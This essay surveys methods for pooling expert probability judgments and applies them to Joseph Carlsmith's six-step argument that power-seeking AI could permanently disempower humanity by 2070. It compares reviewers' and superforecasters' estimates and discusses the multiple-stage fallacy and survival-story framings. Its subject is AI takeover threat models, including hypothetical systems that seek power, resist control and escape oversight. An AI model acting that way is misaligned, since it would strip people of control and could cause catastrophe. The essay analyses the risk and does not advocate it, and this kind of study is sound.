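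Averaging does not usually preserve experts' shared judgment that two events are independent. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that linear pooling of two people's opinions preserves this judgment only if one person has all the weight or they assign the same probability to one of the events. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, adds that, with few exceptions, no averaging method that gives experts equal weight can preserve every shared judgment of independence.

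Keith Lehrer and Wagner argued in 1983 that this does little harm, because groups seldom care about the connections that averaging creates. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree, citing an argument that such a group can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In the example, the group might price a bet on both steps at 41 cents per dollar, but also at 25 cents because everyone thinks the steps are independent. It could then buy the bet for 41 cents and sell it for 25. If the group sticks to 41 cents, it avoids this loss but must abandon a judgment that all its members share.

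Geometric pooling handles this case better. If the panel pools over all four combinations of true and false for the two steps, each combination gets 0.25, and the steps stay independent. With a longer list of outcomes, though, geometric pooling does not preserve independence for every pair of events. Elkin and Pettigrew state that no multiplicative rule, the family that includes geometric pooling, always preserves independence unless one person decides. Wagner suggests looking for methods that preserve the important judgments of independence in a panel's actual opinions, instead of a rule that works for all possible opinions.

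Elkin and Pettigrew find that keeping the members' probabilities as a set, without reducing them to a single number, meets all their requirements. Experts 1 and 2 would report 1 per cent and 81 per cent for the conclusion, and both would report that the steps are independent. Like publishing the ballots, this leaves the decision to the reader. Elkin and Pettigrew concede that the set can be too inclusive, since an expert with an extreme and baseless opinion gets the same place in it as everyone else.

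### Pooling the premises first

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop a premise-based procedure for probabilities. As in Dietrich and Mongin's rules for votes, the panel settles each premise separately. It then gives all other events probabilities consistent with those of the premises. Dietrich and List also require that if every member is certain of something, premise or not, the panel is certain of it too.

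If an argument has at least three logically independent premises, the panel can meet these two requirements only by using a weighted average for every premise, with the same weights each time. With only two such premises, the panel must still use the same formula for both, but the formula need not be an average.

Taking the median fails in the drug committee's case. Suppose that each of the three members is certain that the drug fails a different test and passes the other two, and so is certain that the health service should not fund it. The median probability of passing each test is 1, so the panel must be certain that the drug passes all three. The average probability is two thirds for each test, which is just low enough that the panel can still be certain, like its members, that the drug does not pass all three. But if the panel multiplied the averages, it would give the drug about a 30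 per cent chance of passing all three.

Dietrich and List do not require a panel to preserve unanimous views of a conclusion. They note, following Mongin, that such agreement can be spurious when members hold it for incompatible reasons. If the panel has to preserve only unanimous certainty about the premises, it must use a weighted average only when the premises are closely linked logically. The separate steps of an argument usually are not, so the panel could use medians instead.

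These results are much less restrictive than those for votes, where similar requirements allow only a dictatorship. The companion paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, characterizes linear pooling for panels that give probabilities for some events but not for all their combinations. For example, a panel member might be asked for the probability of rain and of a rise in interest rates, but not for the probability that at least one of them happens.

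The theorems do not determine whether the panel's answer should be 0.25 or 0.41. If a panel gives each of two events a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from zero to 0.5. Dietrich and List suggest that the panel could also pool the members' estimates of how strongly the premises are correlated. If experts 1 and 2 both say that the steps are independent, the panel would keep that judgment and arrive at 0.25. The theorems also apply only to probabilities of events, not to conditional answers such as "step 2, if step 1 is true", so they do not directly support averaging the conditional answers in a chain.

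### Experts with separate evidence

An average can never be higher than the highest individual probability, but sometimes a panel should be more confident than any of its members. In an example that Elkin and Pettigrew take from David Christensen, a doctor who is 97 per cent sure that a dose is right learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 per cent sure of it. The colleague's probability should probably make her more confident, even though it is slightly lower than her own.

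Whether experts have separate evidence can make a large difference in a long argument. Suppose two experts start by giving each of six independent steps an even chance, and each then reaches 80 per cent on every step from separate evidence. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds of each step by four, so together they should put every step at 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. The probability that all six steps are true is then about 70 per cent. If both experts reached 80 per cent by reading the same papers, that probability is about 26 per cent.

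Combining only their conclusions in this way would mislead the panel, because it treats the chain as having started at even odds. Two probabilities of 26 per cent then give 11 per cent. But the chain started at 1.6 per cent, so 26 per cent reflects strong evidence in its favour. The panel can see this from the experts' views of the steps, but not from their conclusions alone. Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. They conclude that geometric and multiplicative pooling can be justified epistemically, and that the choice between those two depends partly on the experts' information.

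### Does splitting a question improve forecasts?

All this assumes that experts can estimate the steps at least as well as the conclusion. In the classic experiments on splitting estimates, reported in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong asked people for quantities that can be calculated by multiplying several others. Splitting the question made answers more accurate when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, and otherwise often made them less accurate. This is only indirect evidence about chains of probabilities. Someone who has no idea how much of a product a country buys may still know its population, but a forecast of an unprecedented event may contain no comparably familiar number.

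The case for splitting a question into steps also depends on how an expert's errors are related. If her errors on six steps are unrelated and each is typically a tenth of the true value, some will cancel, and her error on the product will typically be about a quarter of its true value. That is an improvement if her direct guesses are often wrong by a factor of two. But if her probabilities are too low on every step, the errors compound. For example, if she says 80 per cent for each of six steps when the right answer is 95, her product is 26 per cent instead of 74. This is one form of what critics of long arguments call the multiple-stage fallacy.

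A panel can look for such errors by asking each expert for the probability of the conclusion as well as the steps, and pointing out any discrepancy to that expert before pooling the estimates. An expert who gives each of six steps 80 per cent and the conclusion 60 per cent must have misjudged at least one of these probabilities, and only she can work out which. For published forecasts about AI catastrophe, the same comparison shows whether the experts' steps and conclusions are consistent.

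## What reviewers and superforecasters said about one AI catastrophe argument

One published argument about AI lets us compare premise-based and conclusion-based aggregation, because a dozen reviewers and then a panel of forecasters gave probabilities for both its six steps and its conclusion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asks how likely it is that AI systems will seek power over humans and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. All the probabilities for his steps come from a few dozen people between 2021 and 2023, so they don't show what experts believe today.

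### The six steps

Each step assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The short names are the ones the reviewers used.

| Step | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% |
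| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
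| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith reports as about 5.

He bases the first figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't defend. He doubts the second mainly because collections of specialized systems, none of which plans or understands power, could do most of the work people want done. He had the most trouble with the third. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. But developers may misjudge a very profitable system, or deploy a risky one because competitors will.

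On the fourth step, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubts that every developer will heed them. He gives the fifth step only 40 per cent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the end of human control. He admits he has thought little about the sixth.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". Low values for every step give about 1 per cent and high values give about 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The researcher Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find any account of which steps had changed.

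If Carlsmith had to vote on each step using his 2021 figures, he would reject steps 3 and 5 and therefore the conclusion, so his own votes would be consistent.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities for each step. The twelve who agreed to have their answers published included philosophers, AI safety researchers and a forecaster, and two stayed anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to publish it in this form.

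The next table gives the published answers in per cent. I the last column, the steps multiplied, is simple arithmetic on each reviewer's answers.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated overall | Steps multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 44 |
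| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | 11 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for steps 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77 | – |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | – |
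| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 | – |

Nine reviewers answered all six questions. Nate Soares merged several steps, David Wallace skipped the last one and Anonymous 2 skipped the third, so the calculations below exclude these three unless noted.

The nine reviewers disagree about where the argument is weakest, though none gave their lowest probability to the last step. David Thorstad, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo gave theirs to alignment difficulty, Christian Tarsney and Anonymous 1 to high-impact failures, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Levinstein to disempowerment, Neel Nanda to incentives, and Eli Lifland to timelines.

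Their comments show the same spread. Garfinkel thought selecting AI systems that don't seek power might be easy in practice. Anonymous 1 accepted that building safe systems would be hard but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before damage reached a trillion dollars. Aschenbrenner thought people could usually regain control, because misaligned systems would face rival systems, better cybersecurity and limits on computing power. Kokotajlo expected such systems by about 2030 and a poor response from governments and companies.

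### Counting the votes

Suppose a reviewer accepts a claim if they give it a probability above 50 per cent, rejects it if they give it less, and abstains at exactly 50.

| Claim | Accept | Reject | Exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Incentives | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 4 | 3 | 2 |
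| 6. Catastrophe | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Conclusion: all six | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Each step has more supporters than opponents. A premise-based panel that ignores abstentions would therefore conclude that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, although eight of its nine members put the chance at 30 per cent or less.

Both causes of conflict appear in the reviews. Five reviewers (Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Tarsney, Thorstad and Anonymous 1) reject the conclusion because they reject at least one step, as in the discursive dilemma. Lifland accepts all six steps but gives the whole argument a probability of 30 per cent, because his modest doubts about each step add up. Levinstein and Nanda reject no step, but each gives one step exactly 50 per cent, and their doubts also leave the conclusion unlikely.

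Kokotajlo casts the only vote for the conclusion. He and Lifland are the only two who accept every step. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives 44 per cent, but he stated 65. The difference may not be a mistake, because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and a catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. If the panel voted on the multiplied figures, however, the conclusion would get no votes.

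The result for the fifth step depends on how the panel treats the abstentions of Levinstein and Tarsney. The step got four of nine votes, so a panel that requires five would reject both the step and the conclusion, and see no conflict. If either reviewer had written 51 instead of 50, the panel would have accepted the whole argument. If the panel counts exactly 50 per cent as acceptance, the six steps get 7, 8, 6, 6, 6 and 9 votes. The conflict is then much clearer, because only four reviewers accept all six.

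Adding the three incomplete reviews changes little. If Soares's 95 per cent for the last three steps counts as a yes to each, every step still has more supporters than opponents. The disempowerment step passes by six votes to four, with two abstentions, but the conclusion gets only two votes out of twelve.

Some of the other procedures avoid the problem but have drawbacks. Pigozzi's method reverses the narrowest majority, which is the one-vote majority for the fifth step, disempowerment. It therefore rejects both that step and the conclusion, since accepting the conclusion would mean reversing a margin of seven votes. Another procedure requires a supermajority large enough to rule out contradictions, which for an argument with six premises means eight votes out of nine. Only the sixth step and the rejection of the conclusion reach that threshold. The panel would report that permanent disempowerment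 would be a catastrophe and that the catastrophe described in the argument will not happen by 2070, but it would say nothing about how hard alignment is.

All these votes concern conditional claims, which makes the steps easier to accept. Garfinkel gives step 2 an 80 per cent chance, but only if step 1 is true, and he thinks step 1 is probably false. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the argument with unconditional premises. Suppose that a step then counts as true only if the earlier ones are true as well, which is the natural reading of claims such as "this power-seeking grows". Each reviewer's probability for a step becomes the product of their answers up to that point, and the votes change drastically:

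| | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 | Steps 1–5 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers above 50% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A panel that votes this way accepts that powerful AI systems are coming, rejects every later step, and never contradicts itself. The reviewers' opinions have not changed. Conditional questions show what members think of each step, but a majority for each step is very weak evidence that the panel believes the whole argument.

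The 50 per cent threshold is also arbitrary. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe has no reason to wait until it is more likely than not. If the panel were asked whether the risk is at least 3 per cent, five of the nine would say yes, and at 5 per cent four would. In a vote on the conclusion at 50 per cent, Levinstein, who thinks the chance is one in eight, votes the same way as Thorstad, who thinks it is one in five million.

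The answers of nine reviewers chosen by Open Philanthropy cannot show how common the conflict is or what AI researchers in general believe. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, and he warns that the people he talks to most are heavily selected for concern about AI. The reviewers included several firm sceptics, but Open Philanthropy decided how many, and the fifth step would have failed if one more sceptic had replaced a supporter. The table does show that informed people who answer the same questions about a real argument can produce this conflict, and their published answers show what causes it.

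### Pooling the nine estimates

Pooling avoids the 50 per cent line, but the panel still has to choose whether to pool the steps or the conclusions:

| | Pool each step, then multiply | Pool the stated overall estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |

With means, working through the steps makes catastrophe look less likely. With medians, it makes catastrophe look more likely.

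The means differ mostly because some reviewers gave high answers to several steps at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland are above average on all six. Multiplying each reviewer's steps and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent, twice the 5.6 per cent from averaging each step first and then multiplying. The remaining 2.4 points, up to the 13.6 per cent mean of the stated estimates, come almost entirely from Kokotajlo, whose stated estimate is higher than the product of his steps.

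The median goes the other way because most reviewers strongly doubt at least one step, but they doubt different steps. The median answers are 65, 80, 65, 63, 50 and 90 per cent, but no reviewer gave that fairly confident set of answers.

One person can change some of these numbers a lot. Without Kokotajlo, the mean of the stated estimates falls from 13.6 to 7.2 per cent. Without Thorstad, the mean rises only to 15.3 per cent, but the median rises from 3.5 to about 6. Leaving him out has the largest effect on a geometric pool of the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe, which rises from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent. A reader can therefore defend a single panel estimate anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent, depending on how the answers are pooled.

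### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are generalists selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review the report and forecast the same questions. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, answered independently. They then discussed and challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgments. Good Judgment collected final answers in May 2023. The table shows the medians.

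| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Steps multiplied | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

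In May 2023 the superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their median estimates for the argument's steps. Eight months earlier it was about a third of the product. This change isn't evidence of how discussion affects consistency, because the group had also changed.

Most of the 21 forecasters gave a first-round overall probability close to the product of their probabilities for the individual steps, but a few were far off. One forecaster's steps multiply to 0.007 per cent, but the overall figure given was 5 per cent. Another's multiply to 0.4 per cent, but the figure given was 15 per cent. The group's medians hide these gaps. The panel would have learned more by asking those two forecasters to reconcile their answers than from any pooling formula.

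Twenty superforecasters gave usable numbers for every step in the first round. With the same 50 per cent threshold, 14, 17, 7, 4, 1 and 11 of them accept the six steps in order, and none accepts the conclusion. The panel rejects the conclusion under both procedures, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma would require a majority for every step, and the third, fourth and fifth steps lack one.

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They gave a 42 per cent chance that the first three would all hold, and he gave 21. Their estimates for the first four, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, were close, at 10 per cent for them and 14 for him. Nearly all the disagreement is about what follows such damage. Carlsmith puts the chance of existential catastrophe at that point at 38 per cent, and the superforecasters'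 medians give 2.

Part of the pattern probably comes from how the forecasters read the first step. In separate questions, they gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, half the chance they gave Carlsmith's systems, which only have to beat the best humans at some important tasks. Carlsmith later noted the difference in definitions but wondered whether it was large enough to explain the gap. If it is, then in half the futures that pass the first step, the systems are well short of general intelligence and much less likely to overpower anyone.

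The conditional structure has a similar effect at later steps. Suppose 100 possible futures pass the first two steps. Carlsmith counts 40 of them as passing step 3 and expects a trillion-dollar failure in 26 of those, or 65 per cent. Forecasters who interpret step 3 more broadly might count 58. If the extra 18 are mild cases with no such failure, the chance for step 4 falls to 26 out of 58, or 45 per cent, even though the forecasters and Carlsmith expect the same number of failures. The superforecasters gave 25 per cent, so this explains only about half of the difference.

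The rest looks like a real disagreement about how societies respond to danger. The early steps concern what engineers will be able to build and what companies will want, and forecasters can extrapolate from recent progress. ChatGPT appeared between the two rounds, and the median for timelines rose. The fourth and fifth steps require governments, companies and rival systems to fail repeatedly, and no comparable failure has ever happened. Forecasters who start from how often similar events have happened will give such steps low probabilities.

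The deadline may matter as well. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. After long discussion, the two groups were still about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. Learning the answer to the most useful short-term question they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. But the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent to AI causing severe harm, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40. Carlsmith's superforecasters also gave a higher probability when the deadline was later. If AGI exists by 2070, they put the chance that losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 per cent.

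The sixth step is partly a question about values. Someone who thinks that AI systems might build a good future will not count human disempowerment as a catastrophe, and a good forecasting record is little evidence of whether that person is right. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not deferring to the superforecasters, whose estimates changed his view only somewhat. If they had assigned the sixth step 95 per cent, as he did, the product of their medians would be 0.5 per cent, still a tenth of his figure.

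### Other estimates of the same steps

For an essay contest in 2022, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He kept most of Carlsmith's structure but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that AGI would be invented, and added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately orders an AI to do harm. His respondents gave high-impact failures a probability of 85 per cent and disempowerment 57 per cent, while the superforecasters' final figures were 25 and 5 per cent. Multiplying the average probabilities for each step gives 18.7 per cent, while respondents' direct estimates of the conclusion averaged 23.2 per cent. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 per cent.

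Bates takes the closeness of these numbers as a sign that respondents were consistent, but it isn't strong evidence of that. As with the nine reviewers, if the same people worry about every step, the average conclusion could be higher than the product of the average step probabilities even if everyone multiplied correctly. The respondents also chose to take the survey, and people who find the subject alarming are more likely to do so. Bates argues for a much lower overall estimate, 1.6 per cent.

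Good forecasters disagree about this risk. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, also discussed Carlsmith's report in 2022. Almost all its members put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5 per cent or more, and many put it at 10 per cent or more. The medians from Good Judgment's superforecasters imply about 0.5 per cent.

Later work has also changed the steps, which makes comparison harder. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. Its claims include a separate one about whether AI systems know they are in training or deployment. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) builds a computer model on Carlsmith's steps. People who discussed the model recommended giving its output no more weight than outside evidence such as market interest rates,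 which suggest a lower risk.

The first three steps depend on the pace of AI progress, and some forecasts of that pace can now be checked. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* scores forecasts from FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. This suggests that the 2022 and 2023 figures for the early steps were too low, if the Good Judgment panel shared the error. It gives no direct evidence about the late steps, where the panel and Carlsmith disagree most.

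## How the choice of steps changes the verdict on AI catastrophe

Kokotajlo and Soares, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, worried that dividing the argument into six steps had itself lowered the probability estimates. Other writers divide the question into two premises, four ways of surviving, or a list of separate routes to disaster. A person can get a different probability from each division without changing their beliefs.

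### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of listing many stages that an outcome requires, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying them to get a number that is too low. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and so at most a 2 per cent chance overall.

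By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. Trump's victory does not prove that Silver's original estimate of 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 per cent is better evidence that it was too low, though market prices also reflected the size of Trump's lead by then.

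The usual mistake is to judge a later stage as things look today, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already happened. Suppose a candidate faces six stages. There is a 10 per cent chance that he is strong and passes each stage 95 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and passes each stage 30 per cent of the time. At the start, his chance of passing any single stage is 36.5 per cent. Multiplying six of those gives 0.2 per cent, but his actual chance of passing all six is 7.4 per cent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong, so his chance of passing the fifth is about 90 per cent.

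Arbital lists other causes. People may overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, and a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages until the product is tiny.

Soares applies this to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who gives every step about 50 per cent to seem reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* steps, which is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version multiply to 77 per cent, and his quick guesses for the six steps multiply to 69 per cent. He had predicted that the longer version would give the lower number, so this is a weak test.

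Carlsmith's figures only partly fit the explanation. His probabilities range from 40 to 95 per cent, and his three-step version comes to about 5 per cent, as the longer one does. But he could have adjusted one version to match the other, so their agreement does not show that the number of steps made no difference.

In his reply, Carlsmith argued that some outcomes do require many things to happen. For example, it is right to multiply small probabilities to get the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that aligning it is a serious problem, and that people fail to solve it. If a common cause links the steps, he would make that cause a premise. He agreed that if the early steps happen, later ones should be more likely, and suggested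 rapid AI progress and incompetent institutions as possible common causes. But he saw little connection between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

The disagreement matters most for the steps on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed, a trillion dollars of damage and then permanent disempowerment. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to cause that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the first step will nearly always be followed by the second. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered changing his estimate. The superforecasters, who put disempowerment at 5 per cent given such damage, must have expected either a wide gap between the two capabilities or an effective response.

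Soares also doubted the response. He noted that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion and predicted that governments would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing, but he expected an AI that killed 50 million people to provoke research bans and intense international cooperation, citing the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. Soares granted that it might, but thought an AI was unlikely to be capable of exactly that much harm and no more.

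### Errors in the other direction

Estimating the conclusion directly can mislead too, because people tend to overrate the probability of a long chain, as Bar-Hillel's participants did with their marbles. In defending his own five-stage estimate, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog says that failing to multiply is also a common error, and that he estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gives a 90 per cent chance that people will build superintelligent AI agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30 per cent that better methods fail too, 40 per cent that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that they can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6 per cent.

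Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that people can intend to make their probabilities conditional and still fail to imagine the conditions properly. He shows how the same method can exaggerate the danger. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive every year of it. If 99 per cent seems a reasonable guess for each year, the chance of disaster over the century is 63 per cent. Choosing modest numbers for each step therefore lowers the probability of whichever outcome requires all the steps. The blogger's chain also omits catastrophe through human misuse of AI, to which he separately gives an 8 per cent chance, three times his figure for the five stages.

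### Kokotajlo's two answers

Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65 per cent, but his estimates for the individual steps multiply to 44 per cent. It is hard to tell whether such a gap comes from the fallacy or from a real difference in what someone is estimating. The question about overall risk did not require reviewers to multiply their steps.

If his steps are right, the other 21 points must come from catastrophes in which at least one step fails. His steps imply a 56 per cent chance that at least one fails, so he would have to expect a catastrophe in about 38 per cent of those cases, which is a high share. Lifland, whose steps multiply to 30 per cent, put the risk of any AI-caused catastrophe at 35 to 40 per cent, which implies a catastrophe in only 7 to 14 per cent of the cases where a step fails.

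If nothing outside the chain matters, Kokotajlo's probabilities for the steps are too low. They average about 87 per cent and would need to average 93 per cent to give 65 per cent overall. Anyone who avoids confident-looking numbers could easily make an error that small on each step. Both explanations may be partly true. A panel could find out by asking him how likely a catastrophe would be if, say, alignment turned out to be easy. Without his answer, the gap between 44 and 65 per cent is not evidence that he committed the fallacy.

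### Asking what must go right

Lifland objected that Carlsmith's steps focus on how a catastrophe might happen, when a reader should ask how humanity could reach a position in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He compared the second approach to a board game, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. Thinking about catastrophe leads people to picture one dangerous system, but safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one.

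Suppose 20 developers each have a 5 per cent chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one deploys such a system is 64 per cent. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it is 5 per cent. Lifland's objection is therefore strongest if developers differ widely. Carlsmith replied that asking for a good future brings in too many other issues, such as other disasters and people misusing well-behaved AI. Lifland answered that one could ask only which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

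Soares wanted people to write a chain of steps for survival as well as one for catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. He gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, as an illustration and not as his own view, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving when at least one fails, its overall chance rises to about 61 per cent.

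The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100 per cent. Anyone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5 per cent and this 22.5 per cent would have 72.5 per cent left over. That remainder covers futures in which humanity survives without meeting the three conditions or suffers a catastrophe without passing the six steps. An expert who writes out both chains has to say what happens in those futures.

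The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their whole analysis around survival. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe two ways in which each could fail:

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
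| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Recent progress, money and talent suggest otherwise |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that make them leave humanity alone | They may compete with people for resources and resist control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the systems, the more reliable oversight must be |

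Cappelen and his co-authors think this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity will survive. They argue that such people would need to be unreasonably confident in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk.

But destruction requires all four stories to fail, so this is a four-step chain too. Someone who gives each story an even chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, gets a 6 per cent chance of destruction, but gets 25 per cent by giving each of the two premises an even chance. Raising the chance for each story to 68 per cent lowers the risk to 1 per cent. These numbers are not extreme, so the charge of unreasonable confidence succeeds only if a 1 per cent chance of humanity's destruction is a significant risk, which it plausibly is.

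Conversely, the stories may fail together. A world too divided to ban dangerous research may also be too careless to monitor it, in which case a 50% chance that oversight works would be too generous. Cappelen and colleagues, however, consider the four difficulties structurally independent. Their estimates also cover a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's run only to 2070, and they count humans as surviving if AI systems rule them but leave them much personal freedom. Their total and Carlsmith's are therefore probabilities of different events.

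### A model with two paths to disaster

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to outperform humans at every economically valuable task arrives within a given period (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it takes over decision-making (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that its goals then conflict with human flourishing (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that, if they do not conflict at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (*p*<sub>4</sub>). Either of the last two leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

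$$\text{risk} = p_1 p_2 \,\bigl[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\bigr].$$

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the risk is 19 per cent, but it would be 6 per cent if catastrophe needed all four things to happen. The risk depends less on the number of questions than on how the connection rule combines the answers.

Growiec and Prettner also show that people can agree on the total for quite different reasons. Here are three of the profiles they made up to match well-known estimates:

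| | Arrival | Takeover | Misaligned | Cannot be corrected | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Takeover unlikely | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Takeover likely, alignment easy | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Median | 100% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 19% |

A panel of three people with these views would agree that the risk is between 15 and 20 per cent. Putting the median answers for the four questions into the formula gives about 33 per cent, which is higher than any member's own estimate.

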